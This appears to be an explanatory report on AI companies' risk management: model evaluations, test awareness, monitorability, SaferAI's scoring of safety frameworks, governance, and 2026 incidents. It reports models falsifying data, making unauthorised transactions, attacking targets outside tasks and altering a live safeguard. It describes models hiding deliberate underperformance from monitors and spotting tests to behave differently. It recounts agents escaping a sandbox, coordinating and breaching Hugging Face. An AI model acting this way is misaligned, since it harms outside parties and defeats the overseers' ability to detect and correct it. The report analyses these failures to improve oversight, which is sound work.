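The browser attack alone took 41 hours of supervised running, and a developer that releases several models a year would struggle to test each one that thoroughly. Microsoft's framework therefore starts with leading indicators, which are signs of a dangerous ability that take less work to test for, and calls for an in-depth assessment only if they appear. At the time of the memo, Anthropic reserved its fuller assessment for models it judged "notably more capable" than earlier ones.

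Anthropic used a comparison of this kind in July 2026. It reasoned in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk (the danger from a model's own behaviour rather than from misuse). The card also reported no new concerning alignment properties. A month earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had rated that model's alignment risk as very low too, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

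The saving in work is justified only if the comparison is sound. Makers of medical devices may also rely on an earlier analysis of a similar device, but their standard requires them to systematically evaluate how differences between the devices could lead to hazards. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI developers do the equivalent. Small differences can add up over successive models. If a developer judged each of four new models about as safe as the one before, but each was really 20% riskier, the fourth would be about twice as risky as the model the developer originally examined (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

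### Choosing safeguards in advance

Safety frameworks settle part of the treatment in advance, whereas the washing-machine firm set its limit in advance but chose its treatment, a second supplier, only after it had looked at the flood. Meta's framework, for example, linked its thresholds directly to decisions to stop development, withhold the model, or release it. Committing in advance is useful despite the weaknesses of capability thresholds, because a company with a finished model and customers waiting has a strong incentive to decide that cheap safeguards are enough.

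Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all of its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. Some Astra work was already under way when OpenAI concluded that the model might be Critical, so OpenAI paused the work that did not comply. How much Astra helps customers depends on who they are. On requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and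 92% under the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders.

### What a model tends to do

AI safety researchers test a model's tendencies separately from its abilities, often by giving it an ordinary task and an opportunity to cheat, lie or exceed its authority.

All the results below come from OpenAI's card. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the test on data labels, and OpenAI ran the others. Most of the tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, and several leave out the safeguards that customers get, so the rates are much higher than one would expect in normal use.

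| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a way round a warning or access restriction (mostly low stakes) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels in simulated research | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs |
| Makes unauthorised transactions in workplace software | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Draws a serious misconduct flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

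The figure for Sol's attacks on planted targets is for maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

The replayed coding tasks come closest to providing the kind of frequency a risk manager would want. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, restored each conversation to an earlier point, and let each model continue with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of the Astra cases, an engineer had asked for an emergency change, and the model altered a safeguard on the company's live systems to get it through.

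At a rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, enough to require a procedure and some staff. However, OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', so the rate may not apply to customers' tasks.

Researchers in a field called interpretability can also look inside a model for signs of what it represents. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This affects how to treat the risk, because clearer rules would do little to stop a model that already recognises it is breaking the rules.

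### Testers from outside

Astra never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested for the same tendency differently, by placing Astra in simulations of a difficult cybersecurity exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra took malicious action against simulated targets outside the exercise. After UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

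This is a good argument for outside testing, because a company tends to test for the failures it has already thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that its result of zero came from two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

Outside tests can also make a model look less dangerous. Irregular, a security firm, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, had watched it break the official release of a browser. The results may differ because the targets were different or because the model had different amounts of time and help. OpenAI still classed Astra as Critical.

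Outside testers usually have less time and access than the developer. Apollo had three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. UK AISI did not complete its planned tests of how easily monitors could oversee Astra when it works as an agent.

### Reporting incidents

Under an ordinary enterprise risk process, the board may learn of a failure from a quarterly report. Astra's internal monitoring system pages security staff, who can stop the work, when it assigns an alert the highest priority. OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to customers. This monitoring can pause many conversations automatically, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misconduct or catch it only after the damage is done.

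Incident reports also improve the tests. UK AISI based its exercise on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, and OpenAI developed its planted-target test after an incident involving its own agents.

### When a model can recognise a test

Auditors often test a control by sampling. If an auditor checks 50 of the washing-machine firm's refunds and finds no errors, she has learned something about the other 10,000, because a past refund stays the same whether or not she looks at it. That inference fails if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

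Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the testers will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.5%. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to 10%.

Testers could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test. Usually they know only how often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned this in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had so little time, the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against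 the model's alignment.

The true rate of recognition is probably higher. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic also underestimated test awareness in Opus 4.8. It adds that the evaluators were largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It faults Anthropic for drawing some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

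Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model's stated belief that its targets are fake is little assurance that real systems are safe from it.

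More realistic tests are a partial remedy. UK AISI used Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, to build a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often in this simulation than with Petri alone.

OpenAI's replayed coding tasks have the same purpose. An AI judge shown a real and a replayed conversation side by side mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Stated test awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

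### From ability to likelihood

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in real use, its test results would not give a risk manager an estimate of risk. Astra solved 38% of Irregular's challenges, but that figure is not the probability of any event outside the laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks don't make clear how a test result translates into the likelihood or severity of harm, and often don't explain how to combine the results of several tests.

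Biology has the same problem. Astra scored 56% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, which is roughly the 80th percentile of human experts. On another laboratory test it scored 41%, below the warning level of 54%. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as able to help novices create known biological threats, but says that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

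A perfect score also supports only a narrow conclusion. Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 control runs where the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. This suggests a true falsification rate below about 0.015% (3 ÷ 20,000, with 95% confidence), but only for that task with those instructions.

### Monitoring that weakens as models improve

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably a person or another model can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does. Much of it has depended on the chain of thought. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

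Part of the decline comes directly from greater ability, because a model that can work out more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. UK AISI tested how well models solve competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. It followed UK AISI's instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

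This weakens capability elicitation too, because testers have to assume that the model is trying. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and conceal it, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. OpenAI concluded that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Monitors detected sabotage much better when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI released the model mainly because its alignment tests showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

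That argument is partly circular. The monitor that counted serious flags in the replayed coding tasks judged misconduct from the chain of thought, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be misconduct the monitor missed. Missed misconduct probably doesn't explain most of the fall, since OpenAI found that highly destructive actions tend to be detectable without any written reasoning. The flag counts alone can't distinguish missed misconduct from a real decline.

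Other developers may go further. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which let a model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. They were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning did not come from the architecture changes.

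OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It plans to publish more about its approach in the coming months. In enterprise risk management, that limit would be a tolerance for the failure of a control, and a risk manager would ask what the number is and who has to act on it.

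## What do the companies' safety frameworks lack by the standards of other hazardous industries?

Other companies, like OpenAI, promise to keep within a limit without giving a number for it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with risk practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and found few numbers of any kind in the frameworks. The twelve companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had made the promise but had not published one.

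### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The study breaks SaferAI's earlier risk management framework, by Campos and colleagues, into 65 criteria. One criterion, for example, is whether a company states the most harm it will accept for each type of risk. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework never mentions, 10% if the framework barely touches on it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). The study scores twelve companies on all the criteria and calculates a weighted average for each.

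The companies' average scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. A company that copied the best clause any competitor had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best clause on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
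| Treating risks (security, safeguards, monitoring) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap between the median and the best practice, at 55 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects a failure to adopt existing methods, since banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. In analysis, even the best practice scores low, perhaps because nobody has yet invented good methods for AI.

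The scores for risk treatment fit that explanation. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft, partly because it named the encryption standards it uses. Cybersecurity is an old field with established practices to copy. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%. The median score was 6% for measures to stop a model that acts against its developer's wishes, where there is almost nothing to copy.

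### Limits that leave out likelihood

xAI's framework comes closer than most to stating how much harm is too much. It sets a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company states what chance of such a disaster it would accept. The answer can't be zero, or neither could release a capable model at all.

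None of the twelve frameworks gives a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. Stelling and colleagues give "<1% chance of >$500M economic damage per year" as an example of such a tolerance. Meta scored highest on defining a tolerance, at 22%, because it describes in some detail the catastrophes it wants to prevent.

Most of the companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, often in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" (a worthwhile amount of help to an attacker). More precise wording would not make them limits on risk, because risk also depends on how many people use the model. Suppose one user in ten million wants to start an epidemic, and a model raises that person's chance of success in a year from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If 100 million people use the model, about ten of them are would-be attackers, and the model adds roughly a 1 in 110 chance of an epidemic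 that year (10 × 0.0009). If a second developer releases an equally capable model to one million people, it adds a chance of about 1 in 11,000. Both models fall on the same side of any capability threshold, but under a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, only the first developer would have to reduce the risk.

A developer can test its model's abilities but would have to guess the other figures, as it already does implicitly when it chooses safeguards. A developer that decides its filters are good enough has accepted some level of remaining risk, and if it doesn't write that level down, outsiders can't question it or notice when it rises.

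SaferAI wants companies to translate their risk tolerance into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a key risk indicator, which approximates the level of risk, and a key control indicator, which approximates how well a safeguard works. For example, if a model scores above 60% on a virology test, its filters must stop 99% of dangerous requests. The company then has to show that meeting the 99% target keeps the risk within its tolerance.

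The frameworks define their risk thresholds better than they define how well safeguards must work once a threshold is reached. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is fairly exact. It is progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company scored above 10% for putting a number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work. Google DeepMind came closest to justifying its pairing of thresholds with safeguards, scoring 50%, because it explains what a thief could do with a stolen model at each level of security.

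The frameworks are also fairly loose about what happens when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% for promising to stop. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

### Risk measured against a rival's model

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Several companies use their competitors' models as the baseline, rather than a world without AI. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what competitors have already released. Anthropic's framework at the time of the scoring said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. OpenAI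 has a similar clause, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "net new" among the conditions a risk must meet before the company tracks it.

This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because one developer's restraint prevents very little if a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

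Assessing each developer's marginal risk stops working when every developer does it. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models without safeguards, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year if either model lacks safeguards and 0.1% if both have them. If the first developer added safeguards, attackers would use the other model and the chance would stay at 1%, so the first developer's marginal risk is zero. The same is true of the second. Each can truthfully report that it adds no risk, even though their combined lack of safeguards accounts for nine-tenths of the danger.

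A developer's own previous model is an unreliable baseline too, because small increases in risk add up from one model to the next.

The obvious remedy is to report the total risk next to the marginal risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now requires something like this. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the industry's total is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit the total risk.

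### Dangers that are not on the list

Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger. The usual ones are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Most companies don't explain why they chose some and left out others.

None of the companies commits to searching for dangers beyond those listed in its framework. Nine scored 0% on this criterion, and the rest scored at most 10%. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hint at such a search. NVIDIA, for example, says it may test for "emerging risks".

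OpenAI used to plan better for new kinds of risk. In the first draft of its framework, it promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding risk categories and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version instead sets five conditions for tracking a risk, including that OpenAI can measure it. That condition suits new dangers poorly, because at first nobody knows how to test for them. OpenAI also keeps a second list for risks that don't yet qualify, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. That helps, but someone still has to think of a danger before OpenAI can add it to either list.

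Cohere left out several risks, including models that replicate themselves, saying that the studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". The washing-machine firm would keep floods on its risk register even if the river's level were poorly measured.

Meta's framework is stronger than the others once a model is in use. It describes regular exercises to find new threats, and Meta commits to designing new tests for any it finds. But a new threat affects Meta's decisions only if a model can carry out the whole scenario, so a model that helps with four steps out of five might not affect them.

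A search can be simple. Stelling and colleagues would accept anything from regularly reading the research literature to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any problem instead of checking for known ones. The study's scores may understate what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it because its framework doesn't mention it.

### A release decision with three lines

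Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model to divide up their risk work. The first line is the people who take the risk, such as the team that builds and sells a product. The second line is the risk specialists, often under a chief risk officer, who set rules for the first line, check its estimates and object when they disagree. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two lines do what they claim. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board and have no part in the decisions they examine.

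Suppose an AI developer has promised that its filters will stop at least 99% of dangerous biology requests. The launch team measures 99.3%. The head of the team, who owns the risk, wants to release the model on Monday because a rival is about to release its own.

The chief risk officer's staff repeat the test with people who keep rephrasing their requests, and the filters stop only 96%. She recommends a three-week delay. The chief executive can overrule her, but she reports her objection directly to the board's risk committee, which can ask him to explain his decision.

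The internal auditor takes no position on the Monday launch. His team has been checking the previous release and found that two of the five promised safeguards were turned on eleven days late, although the launch team had told the board that all five were running. The committee therefore has reason to distrust the launch team's figures in general. It backs the delay and asks the auditor to confirm, before the model is released, that the safeguards are running.

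With only the first line, the directors would have seen the 99.3% and probably approved the release.

### What the companies promise on governance

The frameworks describe reasonably well how the company decides whether to release a model, but they provide much less for anyone who might object.

| Element | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for go or no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | Only xAI and Cohere score below 50% |
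| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight score 0% |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Meta is next, with 25% |
| Central team that coordinates all AI risk work | NVIDIA, 50% | None scores above 25% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine score 10% or less |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a chief risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the job belongs to the first line or the second. It is still unclear under the July 2026 policy, in which the officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy and oversees its implementation. In the example above, the chief risk officer would approve the launch and then rule on whether her approval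 followed the rules. Anthropic limits this somewhat by letting staff report breaches to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by having an outside firm check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were good.

OpenAI has a better second line on paper. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, a board committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, and the framework gives internal auditors no role. CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* (2025) describes a senior post in the team that oversees testing before release. The holder would lead the framework and build its evaluations, so they couldn't also be the independent check on those evaluations.

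Being large doesn't seem to improve a company's governance score. Microsoft scored 25%, Amazon 21%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Companies of this size almost certainly employ internal auditors already, but of the four, only Microsoft clearly includes them in its framework, and the study left it unclear whether they would examine the risks or just the paperwork. For the other three, the cheapest improvement would probably be to have their existing auditors cover AI risk.

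### How much weight the scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field this young. That is a good reason not to read 18% as a failing grade. But neither point explains why so few companies have adopted clauses that their competitors have published. Some of those clauses may have been easy to write, though. Companies outside the five leading developers have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company with weaker models may never have to act on its promises.

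The study scores only what companies write in their frameworks, so a score can overstate what a company does. xAI's framework, for example, committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card. A score can also understate a company's practice. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, and now mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Its score fell, though the councils may be working exactly as before. The study also doesn't judge whether a promised process is any good, so a company can earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

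Companies sometimes report on their own conduct. Anthropic's public log of its policy records that, under the first version, the company finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It may well be right, but at a bank an auditor would have made that judgement.

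The study uses SaferAI's own framework as its benchmark, and three of the study's six authors wrote that framework. A high score therefore mainly shows that a company's document resembles SaferAI's advice. That advice has some outside support, since many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly endorsed in a 2023 survey. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and G42 came third overall. Without G42, the best score for a risk committee of managers would drop from 90% to 25%, so the best scores on governance are high partly because of a document that SaferAI helped to draft.

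The ranking also depends on the weights, which the study sets equally across its four dimensions. Without governance, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, by about 33% to 29%, and G42 falls from third to fifth. The general finding is more robust than the ranking, because no company reaches 50% in any of the four dimensions.

Other scorecards rank the companies differently. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, effectively a tie, but AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, also rates Google DeepMind higher in its AI Safety Index, based on 33 indicators in six areas. The last two scorecards count things such as safety research and model cards. Meta seems to have written the more explicit framework while doing less of the other work, and someone who wants to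 know which company is safer should probably give the framework less weight than SaferAI does.

### What the developers have borrowed

AI developers have borrowed some older safety practices. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. The comparison is limited because Anthropic was writing rules for models that did not yet exist, while a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is about to handle and has long experience of how well a sealed cabinet will contain it.

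It has since partly given up the idea. The current policy still uses the levels to describe present safeguards, but says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid" and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. This is close to another idea from older industries, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

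Other companies have also borrowed existing methods. Google DeepMind refers to security levels from the research organisation RAND. NVIDIA scores hazards by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, much as car engineers have long ranked possible faults. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. Developers therefore did not start from nothing, but they have borrowed ways of sorting hazards and arguing about them more readily than ways of giving someone else the power to veto their decisions.

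### Revisions since the scoring

Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out on its own from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if one developer paused and others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

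Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards before going ahead. It does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when it would lose the most by pausing and when the marginal-risk argument is most tempting.

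In return, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the report's own list of threats is sufficient. This is an advance on a bare threshold because a critic can challenge one claim at a time. Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but the claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which two readers could easily interpret differently.

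Outside review of a report is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

Reactions to the new policy were divided. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. These views are compatible, because breaking a promise can do damage even when keeping it would be unwise. On SaferAI's criteria, the new policy would presumably score lower on its provisions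 for stopping development and higher on reporting.

Anthropic at least explains its changes. It issued four further versions between April and July, each with a list of changes. The July version narrows the threshold for automated AI research and gives the reason. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but overall progress stayed steady because other things had slowed down.

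Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks during the study without clear justification. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with "we may notify". Google DeepMind had used a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but removed the figure in version 3.0 of its framework.

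Anthropic has also shown that a company can slow down without a pledge. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment standards, and that no incident prompted the decision. This is some evidence that the new policy will not end pauses altogether. But the delay was the company's choice, and nobody outside it could have predicted the delay from the policy or insisted on it.

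According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching the thresholds in it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls that begin well before release, with sealed test environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a new model.

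It is less clear who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records the company's reply that the team still exists. An internal auditor could tell the board which account is right, but the framework that SaferAI scored doesn't assign an internal auditor that job.

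## What did the incidents of 2026 show about risk management at the AI companies?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into systems that their developers never meant them to access, mostly during tests or training. The accounts published afterwards show some of what the companies did in practice, as opposed to what they had promised in their safety frameworks. A risk manager would want to know whether anyone had identified the hazard, what warnings came first, who could stop the work, how soon the people affected were told, and what changed afterwards.

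### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and four private code repositories.

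OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) shows that the company had identified part of the hazard, since it had built the test environment to prevent unauthorised connections. It had not planned for the possibility that agents in separate tests would find each other and cooperate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

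The warnings began well before July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
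| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

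The restart on 7 July was probably the worst decision. OpenAI had fixed the flaws and reported one to the software's maker, as a security team should after an outside attack, but the attacker was its own model, which it was about to run again. The research model had done part of its training with the message board and the unintended internet access available, so closing one route did not remove its habit of using such routes, and its agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

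### Treating a warning as a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Airlines ask their staff to report near misses and investigate them much as they would accidents, because near misses are more common and often have the same causes. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July was a near miss, since it caused an outage inside the company but harmed nobody outside. OpenAI's responders found out how the agents had taken control. A near-miss investigation would also have covered why they did so and whether they would try again.

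The test itself was part of the reason agents misbehaved. In OpenAI's attempts, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of time had started looking for ways to cheat. An ordinary investigator could have noticed this by asking which agents were misbehaving.

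Finding the rest of the answer required specialists. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from old training runs, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. This behaviour had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Security practitioners have described the breach as mainly a failure of incident response, as in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. These explanations are compatible because alignment concerns why the agents attacked and incident response concerns why nobody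 stopped them.

OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, responders needed a reason to stop the test. The company is also setting out who may halt a test, tell outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour after studying this case, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

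### What the outside investigators could examine

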